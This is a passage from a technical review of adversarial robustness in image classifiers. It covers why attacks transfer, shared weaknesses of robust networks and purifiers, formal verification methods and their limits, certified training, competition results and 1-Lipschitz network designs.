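For a given L2 length, this is largest when δ points in the direction Eᵀ(w_k − w_j). In the trained networks, E stored the evidence for each class in roughly the same direction as that class's vector. The best change to an input number belonging to class i is therefore proportional to w_i · (w_k − w_j). If all the class vectors are perpendicular, this is zero for every class except j and k, but under superposition it is usually nonzero for other classes too.

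The formula predicts the direction of attacks well. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on larger versions of the four-class task and attacked them with projected gradient descent, which doesn't use the formula. They compared the attack's direction with the predicted one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

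The formula also accounts for why attacks transfer between networks. It depends only on the angles and lengths of the class vectors, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attack, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. Stevinson and colleagues varied how much the training data constrained the arrangement. When the inputs were unrelated, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

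The evidence from real images is more mixed. The same group trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores, and tested whether the class vectors predicted how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. With 2 dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89, but the narrow layer reduced accuracy to 59%. With 10 dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation was only 0.16. Crowding in the final layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network. It may matter more in earlier layers, which are harder to examine because nobody knows in advance which concepts they store.

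Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The linear classifier with 3,072 inputs had no superposition, because it had only one direction to store, and it was still easy to fool.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, increasing superposition reduced robustness, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They trained a second network to reconstruct ResNet-18's internal activity from a few concepts at a time, and its reconstructions were more accurate when ResNet-18 had been adversarially trained. Less superposition would produce that result, but so might one of the many other changes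 that adversarial training makes to a network.

Superposition and non-robust features are compatible explanations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelled images worked as training data because the perturbations activated mixtures of useful concepts. In both accounts, transfer also stems from the data, which supplies the fragile patterns in the non-robust features account and shapes how concepts are arranged in the superposition account.

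### Robust networks with the same weak spots

Adversarial training pushes networks away from fragile patterns and towards features that people recognise. There are fewer of these features, so robust networks might be more alike. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested this with 36 network designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the target networks' average accuracy on transferred attacks for some of the pairs. Low accuracy means strong transfer.

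| Surrogate | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The adversarially trained targets have an accuracy of about 59% to 69% on unaltered images. Compared with that baseline, attacks from ordinary surrogates reduced their accuracy moderately, while attacks from other robust networks reduced it severely. However, the attack budget was 16/255, eight times the size of the perturbations used in their training.

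A perturbation budget of 16/255 can damage a picture enough to mislead many networks, whether or not they share a weakness. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of this damage from that of shared weaknesses. They cut the budget to 4/255 for their main tests. In others they kept 16/255 but required the attack to produce a particular wrong label, because damage may make a picture unrecognisable but will rarely make a network choose that label. They also aimed to use only images that every system had classified correctly before the attack.

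Their most striking result concerns purifiers, programs that clean an image before it reaches a classifier. They tested eight, including blurring, JPEG compression and diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it. An ordinary attack, designed without accounting for the purifier, succeeded on about 16% of images on average. An attack designed against one diffusion purifier, which was not among the eight, succeeded on 58% to 96%. Its average success rate was 79.5%, or the reported 80.4% if the same classifier with no purifier is included.

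Distortion alone is unlikely to explain this. The stricter test, which required a chosen wrong label, had almost the same average success rate of about 81% against the eight purifiers, though with the larger perturbation budget. The purified systems' reported accuracy on clean images ranges from 87% to 98%. If those figures refer to the same images, a few of the counted successes were images the systems already misclassified without the perturbation.

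It is less clear whether the attack succeeds because the purifiers share a weakness or because they all fail to remove a hard-to-remove perturbation aimed at their shared classifier. All the systems used the same ResNet-50, which the attacker knew, and the attack also worked on 88% of images without a purifier. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer. Attacks made against a simple blurring filter succeeded on only 7% to 13% of images for four of the five diffusion purifiers. This shows that the choice of surrogate matters, but only a test with different classifiers could settle the question. Under either explanation, switching at random between these purifiers would add little protection.

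Adversarially trained classifiers held up much better. At 4/255, attacks made on one robust classifier fooled another on 5.8% of images on average, while direct attacks succeeded on 14% to 42%. Attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust one on 0.4%. These results agree with Awad and colleagues' finding that robust networks are more vulnerable to attacks made on other robust networks than to attacks made on ordinary ones, but the danger is small at this budget.

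Transferred attacks came closer to matching direct ones among three robust image encoders, which process the pictures in a question-answering system. Attacks made on one encoder succeeded on 6% to 12% of images when tried on another, while direct attacks succeeded on only 13% to 14%. Wang and colleagues warn that transferred attacks may improve as direct attacks do, but their experiments did not test this.

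## How can a computer prove that a trained network is robust?

A verifier has to show that the margin stays positive everywhere in a perturbation ball, which contains far too many points to test one at a time. A ReLU network is linear within each of many flat-sided regions, and a computer can easily find the lowest value of a linear function in such a region. The verifier can therefore check regions instead of individual points, but the number of regions makes this difficult.

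A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose its margin is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

and x can be anything from −1 to 1. The first unit outputs x when x is positive, and the second outputs −x when x is negative, so the margin equals 1.5 − |x|. Its lowest value is 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, and the network is therefore robust. A verifier has to prove this without noticing that the two units add up to |x|.

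### Checking every case

A ReLU unit has two phases. It is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once we choose a phase for every unit, the network is linear, and linear programming (a standard way to minimise a linear function under linear constraints) finds the lowest margin for that combination of phases. With two units, there are four combinations to check.

| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Lowest margin |
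| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | 0.5 |
| Active | Active | 0 only | 1.5 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 only | 1.5 |

All four are positive, which proves robustness. But each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give about 10⁹⁰. A stable unit, which stays in one phase throughout the ball, doesn't need to be split into cases. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may still try every combination of phases for the other units.

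In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver that puts off these choices for as long as it can. The solver checks whether any allowed input brings the margin to zero or below. It gives every quantity in the network a trial value, even if some values contradict each other, and then repairs the contradictions one at a time. In the example, it might try x = 1 with unit outputs of 1 and 0.5, which would make the margin zero. The second output is wrong, because ReLU(−1) is 0, and correcting it raises the margin to 0.5. If such repairs keep failing, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one for each phase of a single unit. Here the outputs add up to at most 1 in either phase, so there is no counterexample.

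Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks have 300 units each, about ten times as many as earlier exact methods could handle. Even so, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that finding the smallest harmful change to one input could take several hours.

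Mixed-integer programming, another exact method, gives each unstable unit a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. The solver then searches over the switches.

The speed of such a solver depends heavily on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues ran one, with a one-hour limit, on handwritten-digit classifiers with only 200 hidden units. It left about 41% of images undecided for an ordinarily trained network at an L-infinity radius of 0.05, but it decided every image for networks trained to be easy to certify, even at a radius of 0.4.

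### Why no exact method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast method.

One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A ReLU network can encode any such list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such unit for each clause and outputs 1 minus their sum, which equals 1 only if every clause holds.

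The inputs could also be fractions, so the network needs a second output to rule these out. This output sums ReLU(v) − 2ReLU(v − 0.5) over every variable v. Each term is zero when v is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes the first output 1 and the second 0 is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that can always find such an input, or prove that none exists, can solve 3-SAT.

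This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) included 100 random 3-SAT problems encoded in a similar way, each with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100.

### Intervals and lines

Most verifiers begin with a bound that is quick to compute and safe, though possibly too low. Interval bound propagation tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each number in the network. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each term with a positive weight and the highest value of each term with a negative weight. In the example:

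1. Both units receive inputs between −1 and 1.
2. Both units therefore have outputs between 0 and 1.
3. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

The bound is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown". The margin cannot be −0.5, because both units would have to output 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Interval propagation gives this bound because it does not track that the two units share an input.

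Linear bound propagation keeps some of that information by bounding each unit's output with straight lines. For an unstable unit, the tightest convex shape around the ReLU function is a triangle with the sides

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation. (The switches in mixed-integer programming produce the same triangle if δ may be any fraction between 0 and 1.) In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so

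ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add these, x cancels out and the sum is at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which is its true minimum.

In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces each unit in the last layer with a line, choosing the upper line if the unit's weight is negative and a lower line if it is positive. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only a linear function of the input remains. The verifier can compute that function's lowest value over the ball exactly, as with the toy classifier. Constructing the triangles requires a range for every unit's input, so the verifier first has to bound each earlier layer, and loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in later layers.

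Any line y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line, but some slopes give much tighter bounds than others. In the example, the margin's true maximum is 1.5. With α = 1 for the first unit and α = 0 for the second, the upper bound on the margin is 1.5 − x, which can be as high as 2.5. With the same α for both units, x cancels out and the bound is exactly 1.5. CROWN, a widely used method, picks each slope by a simple rule, and its successor α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

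Branch and bound combines these quick bounds with case splitting. If the first bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem, either by input range or by the phase of an unstable unit, and bounds each part. It drops every part whose bound is positive and keeps splitting the rest. In the example, after a split at x = 0, even interval bounds are tight enough. In the right half, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. The same bound holds in the left half by symmetry.

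With enough splits, every unit becomes stable and linear bounds become exact, so the method is complete, but it can take exponential time. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as another method of this kind, though Reluplex apparently does not prioritise the more promising parts.

### Where relaxation stops

A tighter relaxation leaves fewer cases to split, but the triangle is already the tightest convex shape around a single ReLU. Salman and colleagues proved that this limits every verifier that replaces each nonlinear function with a convex shape based only on that function's own input range. They called the limit a convex relaxation barrier. It applies whenever the set of allowed inputs is convex and the nonlinear functions within a layer act on separate inputs. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling over non-overlapping windows all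 meet the second condition.

The barrier does not apply to branch and bound, to relaxations that treat several units jointly, or to certificates based on Lipschitz constants or added noise.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the best bound the class allows, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives results for three digit classifiers with 200 hidden units. The attack column shows the share of images that the network still classified correctly under projected gradient descent, and the other columns show certified accuracy.

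| Training and radius | Attack | Mixed-integer solver | Best relaxation in the class | Fast linear bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 89.9% | 86.5% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| For certification, 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

On the adversarially trained network, even the best relaxation certified far fewer images than the mixed-integer solver, even though the solver ran out of time on some images. The gap between the two methods was small on the network trained for certification.

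The triangle relaxation is exact for the running example, but that network has only one input. With two inputs it can fail on a function as simple as the larger of x₁ and x₂, which a network can compute as

x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs are between 0 and 1, the network's true output is at most 1. The triangle bounds the unit's output above by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the total is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1.

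A relaxation can give a tighter bound if it uses x₁ and x₂ separately and not only their difference. It can then add the constraint that the unit's output is at most 1 − x₂, which lowers the bound to 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) developed a tighter relaxation of single units that overcomes the barrier, and a fast version of it outperformed every method that the barrier limits.

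Multi-neuron relaxations go further and constrain several units together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that these have a barrier too, and checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. In their example, the first layer of a network has two outputs. The pairs of values it can produce form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin arms that reach along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The remaining layers compute

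|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

which is never below 1 on this set. But any convex set that contains the ends of both arms also contains the point halfway between them, (1, 1), where the expression is 0. A convex relaxation that works layer by layer therefore cannot prove a bound above 0, however many units it treats together.

Relaxing several layers at once would solve this example, but inserting enough layers that merely copy their input would keep the relaxation from spanning all the important ones. Mao and colleagues proved that for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, even the best relaxation spanning that fraction is inexact for some networks, and the error can be arbitrarily large. Similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh networks.

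Splitting the problem into parts restores completeness. If each method splits until it can guarantee exact bounds, the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation never needs more parts in the worst case than a single-neuron one, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each part takes longer to bound, so the total time may not fall.

Mao and colleagues also proved that one can rewrite any ReLU network so that the best layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact on a given region. The method is to clip the output to its true range. In the running example, the margin is never below 0.5, so this network computes the same function on the interval from −1 to 1:

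0.5 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

The last ReLU cannot output less than 0, so the lower bound is now exactly 0.5. The clip is no use for verification, because whoever adds it must already know the answer.

Simple intervals are enough to bound the clipped example, so this trick doesn't need a multi-neuron relaxation. Mao and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier result, from *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs gets exact bounds from a single-neuron relaxation. That result can be true only if the bounds must also be exact on every smaller box, because clipping would give exact bounds on a single fixed box.

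### Training a network that is easy to certify

The barrier theorems show only that each relaxation fails on some network, so a developer can still try to train a network on which a chosen relaxation works well. Certified training does this by replacing the attack in adversarial training with a bound. The interval version computes a lower bound on the score of the correct class and an upper bound on the score of each rival, then calculates the loss as if the network produced all these scores at once. Unlike the loss in adversarial training, this loss is never below the true worst-case loss.

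Suppose training can adjust a positive weight w in the margin

1.5 − w(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)).

The true minimum is 1.5 − w, and the triangle relaxation finds it exactly. The interval bound is 1.5 − 2w. A network with w = 1 is therefore robust, but the interval bound can certify it only if w is below 0.75, so interval training will push w below that value. This makes the network less responsive to its input, which is one reason interval training tends to reduce accuracy.

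Tighter bounds impose less of this unnecessary restriction, but training with them has consistently given worse results, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They describe two explanations from earlier work. One is that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and hard to optimise. For example, if a rule switches a unit's lower line from y ≥ 0 to y ≥ z, a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. The other is that interval training changes the network until the intervals are fairly tight, and training with other relaxations does not have this effect. The looseness of intervals on an ordinary network therefore matters less than their looseness on the network that training produces.

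Newer methods reduce the restriction by training on something between the attack's loss and the interval loss:

- SABR finds an adversarial example and computes intervals only for a small box around it. In the running example, the box might run from 0.6 to 1. The second unit is then inactive, and the interval bound is exactly 0.5.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the second, so that the attack's underestimate partly offsets the intervals' overestimate.
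- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses.

The resulting loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it doesn't prove that the network is robust. The final certificates don't depend on this loss, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

Melis and colleagues propose AD-CERT, which adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design as the student. An attack perturbs each training image to fool the student, and the student learns to give the perturbed image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. A second term in the loss adds the interval bound with a small weight, which ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05 in one set of tests. Lowering the weight raised certified accuracy at first, because the network became more accurate, but below a certain point the verifier could prove much less.

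The teachers show that a network can be robust to attack but hard to verify. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the teacher kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student kept 68.4% under attack and reached 65.1% certified accuracy.

It is less clear that the teacher causes the improvement. The best earlier figure in the comparison by Melis and colleagues was 64.6%, and MTL-IBP had 64.4%. But Ladner and colleagues list a seven-layer network trained with MTL-IBP that reached 66.0% at the same radius, so careful tuning of an older method can evidently matter as much as distillation.

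### What intervals can certify in principle

Interval training can make the bounds tight, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* that no network can compute a non-invertible function with interval bounds that are exact everywhere. The theorem must exclude some simple cases, since a constant function is also non-invertible and intervals bound it exactly. The problem arises with functions that rise and then fall. The running example is non-invertible because x and −x give the same margin. Its clipped version has an exact bound on the interval from −1 to 1, but between −0.5 and 0.5 the interval bound is 0.5, although the true minimum there is 1.

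Mirman and colleagues derive a paradox from this theorem. Every dataset has a robust classifier, but for some simple datasets, interval analysis cannot prove any network robust.

This seems to conflict with the interval universal approximation theorem, which *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews and extends. The theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error tolerance, there is a network whose interval bounds are within that tolerance on every box.

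The two results are compatible because one requires exact bounds and the other allows a small error. For example, three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2 could have classes A, B and A. The score 1 − |x|, where a positive value means B, gives the correct class at every distance below 1 from each point. At a radius of 0.9, there are gaps between the regions to certify, so a network with a small enough error can certify all three. As the radius approaches 1, the gaps close and the allowable error shrinks to zero. The paradox must therefore concern cases where the regions leave no gap, or where one network has to work for every radius up to the limit.

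Hwang and colleagues proved a stronger version for networks that compute in floating-point arithmetic, which networks use in practice. The target can be any function, continuous or not, and the interval bounds exactly match the range of its rounded version on every box with inputs between −1 and 1. The result holds for almost all common activation functions, and even for networks without any. With real numbers, a network without activation functions can compute only linear functions, but rounding makes addition and multiplication slightly nonlinear.

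It follows that if an ideal robust classifier exists in floating-point arithmetic, there is also a network that gives identical answers and that interval analysis can certify. The theorem doesn't show how to find the ideal classifier in the first place. But it does mean that the low accuracy of today's certified networks is not due to a lack of suitable networks in principle. (Whether certificates computed for real numbers survive rounding is a separate question, covered later.)

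### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The annual VNN-COMP contest runs verifiers on shared problems, on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported eight teams and 25 problem sets. The 2026 contest had 13 verifiers and 30 problem sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. An AI coding agent did most of the work on it over two months.

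The table gives the winner's results on five of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
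| Traffic signs, mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

ACAS Xu problems that once took up to several days now have a limit of about two minutes, and the winner solved many of them in around two seconds. The rest of the table shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and the winner left more than a third of their problems undecided at a radius of only 1/255. Their problems were harder by design, because the organisers of that set had removed images that simple linear bounds could certify. (Attention also needs bounds of its own, which a later section explains.)

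SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, but never splits a problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total. The gap in proofs gives some idea of what splitting adds, though SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which may account for part of the difference.

Networks from certified training are easier to verify than most, but verifying them can still be slow. Before the contest, α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 robustness problems on six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and ran out of time on 5% of them. On a wider network for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, it ran out of time on 14%. Each timeout on a robust image lowers certified accuracy.

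A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the program that produces it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The winner received one, on a problem set with hidden counterexamples designed to expose unsound verifiers. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any rival. It had made errors on other sets, and the transformer set is poorly suited to exposing unsound proofs because its designers had removed the images for which their attacks found counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues want future contests to require proofs that a separate program can check.

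## Can a network be built so that its robustness is known in advance?

Verifiers search for a separate proof for each input after training, and they often run out of time. A designer can instead limit the network's Lipschitz constant before training. Certifying an input then takes one subtraction and one division, using scores the network already computes. Brau and colleagues review ten years of such designs, most of which certify robustness to changes measured in L2 distance.

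### From a margin to a radius

The toy classifier used only one number, the score of A minus the score of B. A network with many classes returns a list of scores, so we need to know how fast the margin between the top two can fall as the list changes. It falls fastest when the winning score drops and the runner-up rises by the same amount, t. The margin then shrinks by 2t, while the list moves an L2 distance of √(t² + t²) = √2 t. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 for each unit of L2 distance the list moves.

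If the whole list has Lipschitz constant L, an input change of size r moves it by at most Lr. The answer cannot change as long as

r < margin / (√2 × L).

Designers bound a network's Lipschitz constant L by multiplying the constants of its layers, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that this product is never lower than L. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. ReLU never magnifies a change, so its constant is 1. A ReLU network with three linear layers of spectral norm 2 therefore has a constant of at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and a margin of 4 certifies a radius of 4/(1.414 × 8), or about 0.35.

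The product of the layers' spectral norms is usually higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. The two are equal only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out along the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they don't change the length of vectors. A chain of them has a constant of exactly 1, so most designs aim for orthogonal layers.

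A large margin does not prove robustness unless we also know L, because multiplying every score by 100 makes the margin 100 times larger without moving the decision boundary. In a CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on an image, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network with L = 1 needed a margin of only 0.34 to certify a radius of 0.24.

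### Keeping the weights orthogonal

One way to get orthogonal weights is to penalise departures from them. If W is orthogonal, then WᵀW equals the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. Parseval networks add the squared difference between WᵀW and I to the training loss, times a constant. With the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty replaces W with

W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

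The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and this step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. Repeating the step turns a value of 0.5 into 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Running it to full convergence after every training update would take too much computation, so developers run only a few steps. The weights therefore end up nearly orthogonal, and the limit on the Lipschitz constant is only approximate.

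Parameterised layers enforce the limit exactly, apart from rounding. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts it into the orthogonal matrix W that the layer uses. One such formula is the Cayley map:

A = θ − θᵀ, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Suppose θ has the rows (1, 2) and (1.5, 3). Then A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). W is a rotation, so its rows have length 1 and are at right angles. Every θ gives an orthogonal matrix, so gradient descent can change θ freely. The map cannot produce some orthogonal matrices, including reflections.

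After training, the developer can store W and discard θ, so a dense layer runs as fast as an ordinary one. Convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights (the kernel) over an image, are harder. Several methods convert the image to spatial frequencies, where a convolution becomes one small matrix per frequency, and apply the formula to each matrix. They must convert back and forth even when the finished network is in use. *Orthogonium* (2026), a code library, offers many of these layers through a common interface.

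Manifold optimisation changes the training update so that the weight matrix W stays orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves this surface because it moves in a straight line. The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface, then multiplies W by a small rotation instead of adding to it. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W stays on the surface. Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolution kernels.

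### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network (one whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1) may still have tiny certified radii if it is trained only to answer correctly. Since the constant is fixed, the network can't widen its margins by scaling up its scores. A hinge loss penalises any margin below √2Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the target radius. Another common loss subtracts √2Lε from the correct class's score, then applies the usual penalty for wrong answers.

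Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the classifier. Their GloRo networks have an extra class, "abstain", whose score is the runner-up's score plus the most that the top answer's lead over it could shrink within the target radius. If the network with a constant of 8 has top scores of 6 and 2, "abstain" scores 2 + √2 × 8 × 0.3 ≈ 5.4 at a radius of 0.3, so the original answer wins and is certified. At 0.4, "abstain" scores about 6.5 and the network abstains. No training image has "abstain" as its correct label, so ordinary training with the extra class included rewards answers that are both correct and certifiable.

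Later losses are more selective. EMMA adjusts the required lead for each rival class, so training concentrates on the rival that is close. Another loss, logit annealing, puts less weight on images that already have more margin than necessary.

GloRo uses one constant for the entire input space, although only the steepness near an input matters for that input's certificate. Leino and colleagues proved that if a network can certify a finite set of inputs using local constants, some other function gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them all with a single global constant. That function's score grows with the distance from a boundary drawn halfway between inputs with different labels, so it is equally steep everywhere. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function.

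### What 1-Lipschitz networks can compute

A network made of 1-Lipschitz layers might be unable to represent the function in that proof. The absolute value |x| is a simple test case, with a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Without limits on the weights, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes it. But the first layer, which maps x to (x, −x), has spectral norm √2, and so does the layer that adds the two outputs. Dividing each layer's weights by √2 reduces both norms to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2.

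Limiting the weights in each layer bounds a network's Lipschitz constant in advance, but the bound can be loose. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proved that if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, a plain ReLU network whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere must be linear. An inactive ReLU blocks part of the gradient, so the gradient can keep its full norm only if every unit that affects the output stays active, which makes the network linear. In practice, a digit classifier with a Lipschitz constant limited to 10 reached only about 8, so a certificate that divides the classification margin by 10 gives a radius about a fifth smaller than dividing by 8 would.

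GroupSort is an activation that sorts the numbers within small groups. With groups of two, it replaces each pair by its larger and then its smaller member. Sorting only reorders numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. For example, GroupSort can compute |x| between two layers of norm 1. The first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the second layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2. GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU, since sorting the pair (x, 0) puts ReLU(x) first, but *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that the converse is not true.

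Anil and colleagues tested several activations on cone-shaped functions of slope 1, where the best possible score was 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.49, networks that sorted pairs scored 0.88, and networks that sorted whole layers scored 1.00. Of the three network types tested in *Sandwich Slice* (2026), only the GroupSort network both used the slope it was allowed and matched the target's shape. Its remaining errors were along sharp creases.

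Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Their proof limits the sum of absolute values in each row of the weight matrices. They left open whether the result also holds when the spectral norm is limited instead, as is usual for L2 certificates.

ReLU can work too if each layer has a shortcut that carries its input forward. The simplest such layer, with a vector w of length 1, computes

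x − 2w ReLU(w · x + b).

The layer leaves x unchanged when the unit is inactive and reflects it across the flat surface where w · x + b = 0 when the unit is active. This folds the space along that surface like a sheet of paper, and folding never moves two points further apart. For a single input with w = −1 and b = 0, the layer computes |x|. For two inputs, folding along the line x₁ = x₂ sorts them, as GroupSort does.

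Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that networks of such layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Their first theorem puts no explicit limit on the input layer, so it does not directly show how to build a network with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant. Their second theorem gives explicit limits for every layer and needs a width only three greater than the number of inputs. For functions with many outputs, which classifiers usually require, Murari and colleagues proved that a similar family of networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, but the networks themselves may not be 1-Lipschitz.

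### The cost of straight pieces

GroupSort and ReLU networks are both piecewise linear. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, showed that this makes certificates too small near corners of the boundary. Take a classifier with the score max(x₁, x₂), where a positive score means class A. Its boundary has a right-angled corner at (0, 0), and its constant is 1. At (0.9, 0.9) the score is 0.9, which certifies a radius of 0.9, but the nearest boundary point is the corner, about 1.27 away. (There is no √2 in the certificate here because the classifier has a single score.)

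The gap grows with the number of dimensions. If the score is the largest of 100 inputs and they all equal 0.9, the certificate is still 0.9, but the true distance is 9.

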